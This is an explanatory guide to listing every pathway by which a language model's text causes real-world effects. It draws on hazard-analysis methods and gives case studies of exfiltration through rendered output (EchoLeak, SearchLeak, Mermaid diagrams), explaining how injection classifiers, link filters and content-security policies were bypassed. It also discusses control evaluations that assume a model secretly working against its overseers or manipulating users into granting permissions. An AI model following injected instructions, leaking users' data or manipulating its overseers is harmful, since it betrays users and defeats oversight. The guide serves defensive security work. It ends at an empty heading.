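# How to inventory every way a language model's text can cause real-world effects

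## When text from a model becomes an action

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output may be an essay, a line of code or a request to send an email, but this text changes nothing outside the model until something receives it and acts on it. A program may run the code, a browser may load an image from an address in the text, or a person may follow advice it contains. Any such recipient is a *consumer*, and a route from the model's text through a consumer to a change outside the model is a *pathway*. An inventory lists every pathway for one particular system, such as a customer-service chatbot or a programming assistant. Engineers can use it to find where an attacker could do damage through the model, and safety researchers can use it to work out what the model could do if it were working against the people who run it.

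The inventory has to describe the whole system, because the model alone has no pathways. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, write a deployed system as

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment it operates in, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it input, reads its output and carries out its requests. (Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "harness" for the loop that does this and calls the prompts and tool descriptions "scaffolding"; many writers use the two words interchangeably.) The same model in a different harness can have quite different pathways. A model that reasons well may have no authority to act, as Zhu and Cai point out, while a weak one may hold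 broad credentials. They also keep the people whom the system affects separate from U, since someone can bear the consequences without having delegated anything.

### One reply and its consumers

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read their mail and add events to their calendars. An employee asks when a supplier is visiting and what to prepare. The model replies with a request to add the visit to the calendar, then a few paragraphs of formatted text. The text includes the supplier's logo, a link to its website and a suggestion to renew the supply contract before the visit.

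The harness gets the reply first and, at the least, adds it to the conversation, so that the model reads it on the next turn. It may also write the reply to a log, or save parts of it in a memory that later conversations draw on. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) warn in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* that if an assistant summarises a malicious document and stores the summary in memory as a fact, the stored text can influence unrelated conversations later. They recommend strictly isolating memory between users, and possibly between contexts for the same user. A reply can therefore open a pathway to real-world effects before anyone has read it, and those effects can come much later.

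Next a parser, a piece of code that picks structure out of text, looks for the calendar request. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* documents that in 2024 the company's Claude models wrote such a request as a block of text in a fixed format, containing a function's name and parameters. Current interfaces give the developer a tidier object, but the division of labour is the same. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It emits a request, other software performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation, where the model may make another request. For most tools, the developer's own code runs the operation. For some, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run it, and they may repeat this cycle several times before the developer's application receives anything. Where a tool runs matters for an inventory because it determines who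 can block the operation beforehand.

The formatted paragraphs go to a renderer, which turns marked-up text into the page that the employee sees. To show the logo, the employee's browser requests the file from an outside server named in the image address, and that address can contain any text the model put there. Díaz and colleagues list this problem among the risks of what they call response rendering. A crafted image address can carry private data out when the browser fetches the picture, and careless rendering can also allow cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that its owner never intended. They recommend that the rendering component sanitise the model's output before displaying it.

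The last recipient is the employee, who may click the link or renew the contract. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, counts people among the recipients of a model's output, which may go to code interpreters, robots, other language models or monitors "(and the people looking at them)". People are not especially reliable at catching bad outputs. They can show automation bias, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. If the employee renews a bad contract because the assistant suggested it, the model's text has had a real effect even though no program treated the suggestion as a command.

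### Declared actions and side effects

The calendar entry is a *declared action*: the designers offered it to the model on purpose, by putting it on a list of tools. The request for the logo is a *side effect*. The browser produced it in the course of its ordinary work, and nobody had offered it to the model as something to do. The renewed contract is a side effect too. (Programmers often use "side effect" more broadly, for any change that an operation makes to the world outside it, so that sending an email through a tool would count. The narrower sense is the useful one for an inventory.)

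A model's text can have side effects in the narrow sense without any tool call, as when the browser requested the logo. Anthropic's guide says of sending emails, writing files and updating records, "The model can describe these actions, but only a tool can perform them." That is fine as advice on building an application but wrong as a general account of where effects come from. The guide later tells developers that if they are writing a pattern match to extract a decision from the model's prose, they should have made that decision a tool call. The advice implies that some developers do this, and when they do, ordinary prose controls a program that appears on no tool list. OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software security flaws, calls the unsafe version of this "improper output handling."

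A tool list is incomplete because it records only what the designers meant to offer. Side effects come from the defaults of other software, much of which predates language models. For example, browsers load images automatically for readers' convenience. A chat window that displays formatted text can inherit this behaviour and let the model contact outside servers, even though nobody decided it should be able to.

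Declared actions can have side effects. A tool for reading web pages has to send each page's address to the server that hosts it, so it can also send information out. Díaz and colleagues mention an attacker inducing an agent to visit an address that contains private data. Listing web browsing as "read only" in the inventory would be misleading, because that describes the tool's purpose and leaves out this effect.

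The record of a conversation also doesn't reliably show what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome, meaning the final state of the environment. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. A transcript can also omit an effect that did occur. The transcript of the supplier conversation would include the logo's address but no sign that a browser had fetched it.

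### Affordances

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, published an early general statement of the idea in 2023, in the framework by Sharkey and colleagues. The framework was meant to tell auditors what to examine. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* summarises the reasoning, which was that controlling the effects of AI systems means acting on the causal chain that leads to those effects.

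The framework starts from effects on the world and works backwards. Effects come from a system's behaviours, which are the outputs it produces in a given context. Those behaviours depend partly on what the system is able and inclined to do, and partly on its *affordances*, which Sharkey and colleagues define as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" available to it. Internet access, a code interpreter and a large number of users are all affordances. The chain continues back to the structure of the trained network, the learning process that formed it, and the computing power and data used in training. It then reaches human decisions about security, deployment and the design of training, and finally the institutions that govern those decisions.

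Separating affordances from ability lets the framework distinguish three sets of capabilities:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any hypothetical affordances.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection lacks browsing as a contextual capability.
- *Reachable capabilities* add whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position. A model that cannot add six-digit numbers, but can browse, could find an online calculator.

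Connecting a model to a new tool doesn't change its absolute capabilities, but it enlarges the other two sets. This is why Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances, even if the model stays the same. An inventory should be reviewed at the same points, because a new plugin, or a chat window that starts to display images, can add pathways without any change to the model.

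Reachable capabilities make the inventory harder, since a system may be able to use one pathway to gain others. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the outside world is a terminal where it exchanges text with researchers. If it were capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access. They report no test of this thought experiment, but it shows that a system can be dangerous even if "text on a researcher's screen" is the only entry in a complete inventory.

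*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a later work from Apollo, adds a second distinction, between affordances and *permissions*, the authorisations a system has to use them. A system might have access to a social media site so that it can read posts, but lack permission to publish any. The playbook advises asking first whether the task requires an affordance at all, then considering "every action that the affordance could enable" and narrowing the affordance through permissions. An inventory essentially aims to list every such action. But permissions work only where software checks them. The browser that fetched the supplier's logo did not check the assistant's permissions, because browsers routinely load the images in a page. The inventory therefore has to include side effects like this one before anyone can consider restricting them.

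### Two adversaries

How much a pathway matters depends on who might use it. When the inventory is used to consider an outside adversary, the danger is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions that did not come from its user but were hidden in content it reads. A web page might contain a line telling any visiting assistant to recommend a certain product. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to phishing, with the model as the target. Díaz and colleagues explain that it works because current models do not rigorously separate instructions from the other material in their input. The hidden text need not look like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like routine correspondence about a company restructuring. In testing, the attack succeeded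 half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

To cause harm, an outsider needs what security engineers call a source and a sink. A *source* is a place where untrusted text enters the system, such as an inbox to which anyone can write. A *sink* is a place where text can do harm, such as a command line that runs whatever it receives. Course slides from UT Austin also list web pages, proposed code changes and out-of-date files as sources, and network connections and cloud services as sinks. The harm is often *exfiltration*, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. The slides give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw, now fixed, that could let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak files.

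In the other use, the adversary is the model. A *subversive model* is one that testers assume to be deliberately working against its overseers, such as a coding assistant that plants a flaw in the program its user asked it to repair. A *control evaluation* tests whether safeguards would hold against such a model, for instance whether code review would catch the planted flaw. Google DeepMind took this approach in a plan it published in June 2026, which posits a "hypothetical AI adversary pursuing undesirable goals in internal deployment", according to PYMNTS's *Google Devises Battle Plan to Combat Rogue AI Agents*. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the company had flagged in an analysis of a million coding-agent tasks came from agents misunderstanding their instructions. Testers still assume subversion so that the safeguards do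 not depend on the model's good behaviour.

Many problems fit neither description. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, an assistant asked to "email Mike" may pick the wrong Mike and send him something confidential. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described an exploit against a coding agent. He then agreed with a reader that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent had never followed a malicious instruction, and called it a "confused environment attack" instead. SecurityBrief UK reported that, in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, an agent pursued the objective its operators had given it by routes they had not intended. It therefore seems sensible to record pathways without first deciding who or what would trigger them, and to consider the adversary when ranking them.

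The ranking changes depending on whether the threat is injection or the model itself. Against injection, a sink matters to the extent that untrusted text can reach the model upstream of it, so an assistant that reads only its owner's notes can have a powerful tool at fairly low risk. If the model is the adversary, limiting what it reads no longer keeps the risk low, because the harmful text needs no outside source. The effects most useful to the adversary also differ. Most attacks that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to send secret information from a conversation to a third party, which puts network requests near the top of the list for injection. A subversive model might do its damage by changing a file or making a bad recommendation, without sending anything out, so pathways that stay inside the organisation move up.

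Human approval is the safeguard that changes most when the adversary is the model rather than an outsider. When OpenAI's software detects that a link would transmit something from the conversation, it may show the user the information and ask for confirmation. This is a reasonable safeguard against an outsider, since the user can recognise a transfer that makes no sense. But if the model is the adversary, it may also have written the explanation the user relies on to decide. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances and permissions. In a control evaluation, the inventory therefore lists the approval prompt as a pathway, with the person who clicks "yes" as its consumer.

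## How to draw up the inventory

Drawing up an inventory takes five steps. The team responsible for a system defines the system's boundary, lists every place where the model's output appears, traces forward from that output to each consumer, traces backward from each effect the team wants to prevent, and writes an entry for every pathway it finds. The steps are based partly on *hazard analysis*, the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does.

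Several research groups have applied one form of hazard analysis, *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), to AI. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, start from the observation that accidents can happen even when nothing breaks. In one of their examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When ferries carried the cars with their engines off, the device disabled them, and nobody could drive them ashore. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device had worked as its makers intended, as a browser does when it fetches an image whose address contains private data.

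An analyst using STPA first identifies *losses*, the outcomes that stakeholders consider unacceptable, such as an injury or a leak of sensitive information, and *hazards*, the states of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. The analyst then diagrams the *control structure*, which shows who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback returns. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it could create a hazard if the controller withheld it, gave it wrongly, gave it too early or too late, or ended it at the wrong time. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause the controller to do any of the things found to be hazardous.

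Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) found in *From Silos to Systems* that these steps apply to AI with few changes. A controller in their diagrams can be a program, a person or a team, and an institution's rules can determine who controls whom. For example, if a hospital requires its doctors to act on an automated sepsis alarm, the alarm system constrains the doctors' decisions. The same diagram can therefore include both people and programs that act on a model's text. An inventory takes less work than a full STPA, though, because it leaves out harm caused by a controller's failure to act.

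### Boundary and surfaces

Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around the parts of the system that its designers can at least partly control. The designers of a nuclear power plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but they can't control the wind. By this rule a customer-service chatbot's web page and database fall inside the boundary, and the customer's own mail program falls outside it.

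The consumers just outside the boundary still need entries, because many of the effects happen there. The boundary mostly determines what the team can do about them. A company can't change how a customer's mail program loads images, but it can decide whether to send that program any image addresses. Limiting each inventory to one phase of a system's life also helps. Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries for each of their case studies. For example, they analyzed the collection of training data for the sepsis alarm separately from the alarm's use on a ward. An inventory of pathways covers the phase when the system is in use.

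The surfaces are all the places where output appears: the website, the phone app, a code editor, email, the logs, and the programming interface (API) through which other companies' software receives replies. Different software handles the same reply on each surface. Logs are easy to forget because people rarely think of them as output. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of security problems in AI systems, notes that an application may keep logs of queries and responses, including sensitive information from a connected service such as a calendar.

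A list of tools mainly helps identify what Google calls "rogue actions", which are unintended actions a model takes through its tools. Google has a separate category, "insecure model output", for text that reaches other systems or the user without proper checks. Identifying those cases requires a list of the surfaces the text reaches.

The best starting point is probably a document the company already has. Brauchler's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, recommends giving security testers a description of the systems upstream and downstream of the model and the data formats those systems expect. It also argues that designers should treat the model as a potential threat actor. A team that does so will list a system that receives the model's text even if the team has no particular reason to expect bad text to reach it.

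### Tracing forward and backward

To trace forward, the team follows a reply to each program or person that receives it. The team asks what each recipient does with the text by default, what it would do with unusual text, and whether it passes anything on. If it does, the team traces what was passed on to the next recipient.

The engineering counterpart is *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), which starts with a fault in one component and works up to its effect on the whole system. Dehlinger and Lutz's *Bi-Directional Safety Analysis for Product-Line, Multi-Agent Systems* describes a version for software in which the analyst applies a few guide words, such as "omission" and "timing/order", to every event. The resulting table has separate columns for the local effect and the effect on the system. This distinction is useful for an inventory because the local effect in a chat window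 may be that a picture appears, while the wider effect is that an outside server has received a request.

Backward tracing starts with an effect and works back through its possible causes to the model's text. STPA works in this direction. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, demonstrate it with a calendar agent that has separate tools for listing events, changing them and sending email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent resolves the clash and emails colleagues about it, but the email reveals details of the appointment, even though there is no attacker and each tool works correctly.

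Doshi and colleagues started with the people affected. They asked what each person values, turned each value into a loss (for privacy, a leak of private information), and looked for behaviour that could cause it. This led them to the combination of reading event details and writing emails. A forward trace that took the tools one at a time might well miss that combination, because it would record "sends email to attendees" as the email tool's normal function and move on. They then wrote rules against the leak and checked them with Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for counterexamples. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found leaks. With them, it found none in the limited sequences of steps that it searched. That result applies only to the tools in the formal model, so if the calendar software also sent its own invitations, it would not cover them.

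Forward tracing tends to miss effects that require two consumers in combination and effects that look like normal operation. It also produces many harmless entries. Backward tracing misses any effect that nobody thought to start from.

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the evaluations comparing STPA with older methods, STPA found every cause the older methods found, and many more. But in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) found hazards that STPA missed. They applied STPA and an older method, FMEA, to a system that warns a driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Both methods found 13 of the hazards, STPA alone found 9, and FMEA alone found 8. One author carried out the STPA and another the FMEA, so some of the difference may come from the analysts, and the study wasn't intended as a quantitative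 comparison. Still, STPA missed 8 of the 30 hazards, which is evidence against Leveson and Thomas's claim.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, complains that published comparisons of STPA with another older method, HAZOP, often set HAZOP experts against STPA beginners and use very simple systems. The comparison that Leveson considers most scientific used expert teams on a real fertiliser plant. The HAZOP team generated 436 actions and still missed a valve requirement that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. This is good evidence that an expert team can miss something important with an older method, but it doesn't show that STPA misses nothing, so it is sensible to trace in both directions when drawing up an inventory.

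Doing both also lets the team check its work. As Dehlinger and Lutz explain, the effects at the end of the forward search should match those at the start of the backward search, and the causes at the end of the backward search should match the faults at the start of the forward one. They tried this on TechSat21, a planned group of satellites. Comparison with the forward table showed that their backward search from "satellite collision" had missed the possibility that a satellite might move to its new position at the wrong time. In an inventory, a consumer that appears in only one trace suggests a similar gap.

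### What an entry records

An entry has ten fields.

- *Consumer.* The name should be precise enough for someone else to find the program or person. "Team chat" is too vague if the chat software both displays messages and fetches the pages they link to.
- *Trigger.* This is whatever sets the consumer off, such as the display of a reply or a job that runs every night. Testers need it to reproduce the effect, and it shows whether the effect could come long after the conversation.
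- *Whether a person must act.* A pathway that needs a click gives somebody a chance to notice a problem. It may not be much of a chance, since Doshi and colleagues note that people who see too many confirmation requests get used to them and stop paying attention.
- *What data can leave.* The answer includes anything the model may have read by that point, because any of it could end up in the text. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool should carry labels stating what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Such labels would help with declared actions. A side effect has no tool description to attach a label to, so someone has to work out the answer by hand.
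- *Who controls the destination.* Sending data to one fixed company server is very different from sending it to any address that the model writes, even if the same program does both.
- *Reversibility.* Staff can restore an earlier version of a changed record. They can't recall information that a stranger has already read.
- *Logging.* Investigators need to know where an effect leaves a record, if it leaves one at all. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that themselves carry out hazard analysis, and one of the hazards it identifies is a call to the model that never reaches a log.
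- *Existing guard.* The entry should name whatever limits the effect at present and the software that enforces the limit. If the only guard is a line in the prompt telling the model to behave, the entry should say so, because nothing outside the model enforces it. (Choosing better guards comes later.)
- *Owner.* This is whoever can change the consumer or its settings.
- *Date last tested.* An old date suggests that the rest of the entry may no longer be true.

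There is decent evidence that organisations need the last two fields. Rismani and colleagues say that one of the main benefits of STPA is that it connects each harm to someone who can reduce it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents. Those documents described restrictions such as lists of permitted commands, but did not specify who writes the policies behind them. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may have someone in this role and not mention it.

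The date matters because, as Leveson observes, accidents usually follow a change. Before a reactor exploded at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014, everyone involved believed that its catalyst could not react with a chemical used to warm the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower change, in which a company keeps granting reasonable exceptions to its restrictions until the restrictions offer much less protection. They also point out that a model upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so it makes sense to record the versions of the model and the consumer next to the date.

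### A worked example

In this invented example, an online furniture shop runs a support assistant that answers customers on its website and in its phone app. The assistant can query the support ticket database, fetch web pages to check on deliveries, and run short scripts to calculate dates and prices. Human agents take over difficult cases. The shop's engineers find twelve consumers of the assistant's text. In the table, "acting" means clicking, approving, copying or deciding something; just having a chat open doesn't count.

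| Consumer | Declared tool? | What happens to the text | Must a person act? | Can it send data outside with no person acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat view | No | The browser displays the reply and loads its images | No | Yes |
| Phone app | No | The app does the same with a different renderer | No | Yes |
| Email notification | No | The mail system sends a copy to a customer who has left the chat | No | Yes |
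| Link preview in team chat | No | An automatic staff alert quotes the reply, and the chat service fetches any linked page | No | Yes |
| Copy button | No | The customer copies the text and pastes it elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Ticket-database query | Yes | The database looks up or updates a ticket | No | No |
| Tool-call parser | No | The parser picks out tool requests and passes them on | No | No |
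| Page-fetch tool | Yes | The tool requests a page from an outside server | No | Yes |
| Script runner | Yes | The runner executes a script and has network access | No | Yes |
| Saved notes | No | The system stores facts for later conversations | No | No |
| Log viewer | No | The viewer shows staff the transcript as plain text | Yes | No |
| Human agent | No | The agent reads a suggested answer and may issue a refund | Yes | No |

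Three of the twelve consumers are declared tools (the page-fetch tool, the script runner and the ticket query). Six of the twelve can send data outside the company without a person acting, including the page-fetch tool and the script runner but not the ticket query. An engineer who reviewed only the declared tools would miss the other four.

A consumer with a "no" in the last column can still be unsafe. The parser sends nothing outside by itself, but it can start a tool that does. A false statement in the saved notes could alter a reply months later. The log viewer has a "no" only because it shows plain text. If someone replaced it with a version that formats replies and loads their images, it would become the seventh automatic route.

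The link preview is the consumer that a forward trace would most easily miss, because the assistant never posts to the team chat. The ticket software does that when it alerts staff to a new reply. A backward trace has a better chance of finding it. Starting from "an outsider receives a customer's data", the engineers ask which of the shop's systems contact outside servers, and the chat service is one of them. Its full entry might look like this:

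| Field | Entry for the link preview |
|---|---|
| Consumer | Team chat service, link preview |
| Trigger | A staff alert quotes a reply that contains a link |
| Must a person act? | No |
| What data can leave | Anything the model has read, including the customer's tickets |
| Who controls the destination | Whoever runs the linked site |
| Reversible? | No |
| Logging | None at the shop; the chat provider may keep a record |
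| Existing guard | None |
| Owner | Undecided: support set up the alerts, IT runs the chat service |
| Date last tested | Never |

This pathway has no owner because each department runs half of it. The first step is to assign an owner, because otherwise nobody is responsible for changing the settings.

Other effects lead to different consumers. If the engineers start from "the shop pays a refund that it doesn't owe", they reach the human agent, who may trust the assistant's suggestion. They also reach the ticket query, because the assistant can add a ticket note that the payments staff later rely on. Neither pathway sends data outside.

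### How fine to make the entries, and when to stop

A reasonable rule is to split an entry when its parts would need different answers in one of the fields. The web chat view and the phone app need separate entries because they display the same reply with different renderers, so fixing one wouldn't fix the other. Browsers don't need separate entries unless tests show that they behave differently. The furniture shop might also split its script runner in two, since staff can delete a file that a script has written but can't take back data that it has sent. The total number of entries isn't a very informative figure.

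The list of effects for the backward trace should be short. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, because gaps are hard to see in a long list. They also warn against naming components at this stage. "The image loader leaks data" directs attention to one program, whereas "customer data reaches someone with no right to it" covers every route the data could take.

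The forward trace can also start with broad entries, with detail added later to those that have serious effects. Carlucci and colleagues included only three controllers in their STPA (the company's safety and security staff, its software engineers and the coding agent) because a full model would have been too dense for their purpose. They describe their results as "exploratory rather than exhaustive". That is enough detail for a research paper, but a company needs more because it will eventually have to change the settings of particular programs.

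Engineers can stop a trace once they can state the effect and nothing under their control receives the text next. A person who reads a reply could do almost anything, so it is probably enough to list what their role allows them to do, such as issuing refunds or changing a customer's address. Entries that turn out to be harmless should stay in the inventory, with the reason they are harmless. Carlucci and colleagues dropped a scenario in which data leaked through side effects, because it looked unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed. They reported dropping it, so anyone who removes one of those safeguards will know to look at the scenario again.

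The whole inventory is ready for testing when the forward and backward traces agree and another pass, preferably by someone else, adds nothing. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same sources would produce different sets of hazards, so two people who trace separately and then compare results will probably miss less than one person who traces twice.

A language model can also suggest candidates for the inventory. Carlucci and colleagues used one for this, and caution that it can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage. The assistant that helps with the inventory also has its own pathways to real-world effects. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* includes among its hazards a doctored system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

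The inventory may be incomplete even if the two traces agree, because both depend on what the people tracing know about the system. If nobody at the furniture shop remembers that the ticket software sends alerts to the team chat, the link preview could be missing from both. Finding consumers like that takes automated discovery and measurements of the running system's network traffic.

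## Images, web pages and diagrams drawn from model text

Two of the consumers in the furniture shop's inventory, the web chat view and the phone app, are renderers. Both can send a customer's data to an outside server without a tool call or a click. Researchers have reported leaks of this kind in many products since 2023.

### How displaying a reply sends a request

Chat models usually write their replies in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which asterisks mark bold type and a hash sign marks a heading. A renderer converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser draws the page from the HTML. The browser can draw bold type from the HTML alone, but it has only an address for an image, so it sends a request to the server at that address and draws whatever comes back.

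The address in that request can carry private data, as with the supplier's logo. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses that browsers request, so collecting the data takes no special software. Microsoft (2025) lists such image requests among the data-theft methods that people have demonstrated against AI systems.

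An outside server can receive a chat window's request for an image even if no picture appears in the chat, as happened in a demonstration in Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*. An engineer who tests a chat window by looking for pictures could therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't load any.

A link can carry data in the same way, but normally only when someone clicks it. Some software opens links by itself to show a preview, which is a separate pathway. Images and links in the same chat window need separate entries in the inventory because images don't require a person to act.

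Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the image problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. According to his post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft fixed its Bing chatbot that May with a *content-security policy*, a list of permitted sources that a website sends the browser with a page. OpenAI showed little interest at first. In December 2023 it added a check on image addresses to ChatGPT but left it out of the Mac and iPhone apps, and Rehberger found ways around it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025.

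By then the problem had turned up in many other products. Google fixed an image leak in Colab, its service for running code in a browser, after a report from Embrace The Red. *Trust No AI* (2024), a survey of disclosed flaws, describes a leak through links in Amazon Q for Business, which Amazon fixed by no longer displaying links. It also describes a flaw that a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. Copilot could put private data in a clickable link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, but two more serious leaks in the same product followed.

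### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 the security research group Aim Labs reported a flaw in Copilot that it named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, Copilot could write private information into an image address, and the employee's browser would send the information out when it loaded the image.

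Microsoft had three safeguards against this. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, each failed for a different reason:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. It depended on malicious instructions looking different from ordinary mail, so the researchers worded theirs as if they were meant for the human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's replies. Markdown has several ways of writing the same link, and the filter didn't recognise all of them.
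- A content-security policy stopped the browser from loading images from any site that Microsoft hadn't listed. This would have worked if a request to a listed site always ended there. But one listed service, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch content from an address that somebody else supplied. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

The policy's failure matters for an inventory mainly because it involves a second consumer, a permitted site that could pass the browser's request on. An entry listing the chat window as loading images "only from Microsoft" would have described the browser correctly but missed that the data could go elsewhere. To fill in the field for who controls the destination, someone has to check what each permitted site does with the requests it receives. Ravia's team found that SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing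 service, could also relay a request, though only after the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it in June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, reports that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. It also mentions new options for restricting Copilot's use of external communications, but doesn't make clear whether Microsoft changed the Teams service as well.

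Willison wrote at the time that EchoLeak was an extended version of a leak already seen in "a dozen different products". That seems right, because although the email and the relay through Teams took considerable ingenuity, the last step was a browser loading an image, a technique Rehberger had reported two years earlier.

### SearchLeak

On 15 June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another leak, in the search page of the business version of Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that needed only one click from the user. A link to Microsoft's own website could open the search page with text already filled in, and Copilot treated this text as instructions. Copilot could then search the user's mail, calendar and files and write what it found into an image address. Even a stolen subject line can be valuable, because email subject lines often contain login codes.

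Microsoft had a *sanitiser*, software that removes dangerous markup or makes it harmless. It wrapped Copilot's reply in a block that browsers show as plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The page displayed the reply while it was still *streaming*, or arriving a piece at a time, so the browser requested any image as soon as it appeared. By the time the sanitiser turned the image into text, the browser had already sent the request.

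The request still had to satisfy the content-security policy, so it went through another trusted service. The policy permitted images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. When someone gives Bing's image search the address of a picture, Bing's servers fetch the picture. The browser contacted Bing, which then contacted the attacker's server. A content-security policy restricts only the browser, so it didn't affect the second request.

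Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025. A review of that list after EchoLeak for services that fetch URLs on request might well have caught Bing. In July 2025 Microsoft wrote that when someone reports a flaw, it protects against the general class of problem as well as the particular case. SearchLeak is fairly strong evidence that Microsoft hadn't done this for trusted services that relay requests.

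Microsoft fixed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) on its own servers, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports no known attacks. Varonis recommends sanitising output at the moment of display instead of afterwards, and reviewing every permitted site that fetches addresses supplied by users. An inventory should list the trigger for a streaming chat window as "each piece of the reply arrives" instead of "the reply is complete", because the text can take effect before the reply is complete.

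Official severity ratings are not much help in ranking such an entry. Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10 on the standard scale, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). A company whose employees receive login codes by email might reasonably rank it higher than either score suggests.

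### Diagrams and scripts

A chat window can contain several renderers, some of which turn text written in Mermaid notation into diagrams. A Mermaid diagram can include an image, so a chat window that blocks Markdown images might still load one through a diagram.

Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes how Rehberger found this problem in Cursor, an AI code editor, after noticing that it could draw diagrams and wondering whether they could contact outside servers. Cursor's developers only partly fixed the flaw in version 1.3. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-61589* reproduces a second catalogue entry, which covers versions up to 1.6 and mentions ways around the first fix.

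INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54132* (2025), the record of the first flaw, notes that a malicious model "might also trigger this exploit at will". A subversive model could write the dangerous diagram, or cause the image leaks in Copilot, without any prompt injection.

A different problem in Microsoft 365 Copilot involved links in diagrams. Cybersecurity News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports that the researcher Adam Logue hid instructions in a spreadsheet and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot collected recent emails and drew a diagram that looked like a login button. Clicking the button sent the emails to an outside server. CyberMaterial reported that Microsoft responded by disabling links in Copilot's diagrams. Users probably lose very little from this fix, since a diagram is still useful without clickable links.

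HTML can do more damage than a diagram because it can contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs. If a chat page inserts a model's HTML unchanged, a script in the reply may run with the same access as the page's own code. This is cross-site scripting, which Díaz and colleagues warn about. An image request can send out only what the model has put in the address, but a script could also read other parts of the page or make requests as the logged-in user. Scripts therefore need their own entry in the inventory.

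Reddy and Gujral recommend blocking all scripts, forms and embedded pages in model output and allowing only a small set of other elements, such as links, emphasis and plain images. Because a plain image can still leak data, they also recommend restricting where images can come from. Style instructions, which set a page's colours and layout, can load outside files too, and engineers who check a renderer only for scripts and images could miss this risk.

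### How the defences compare

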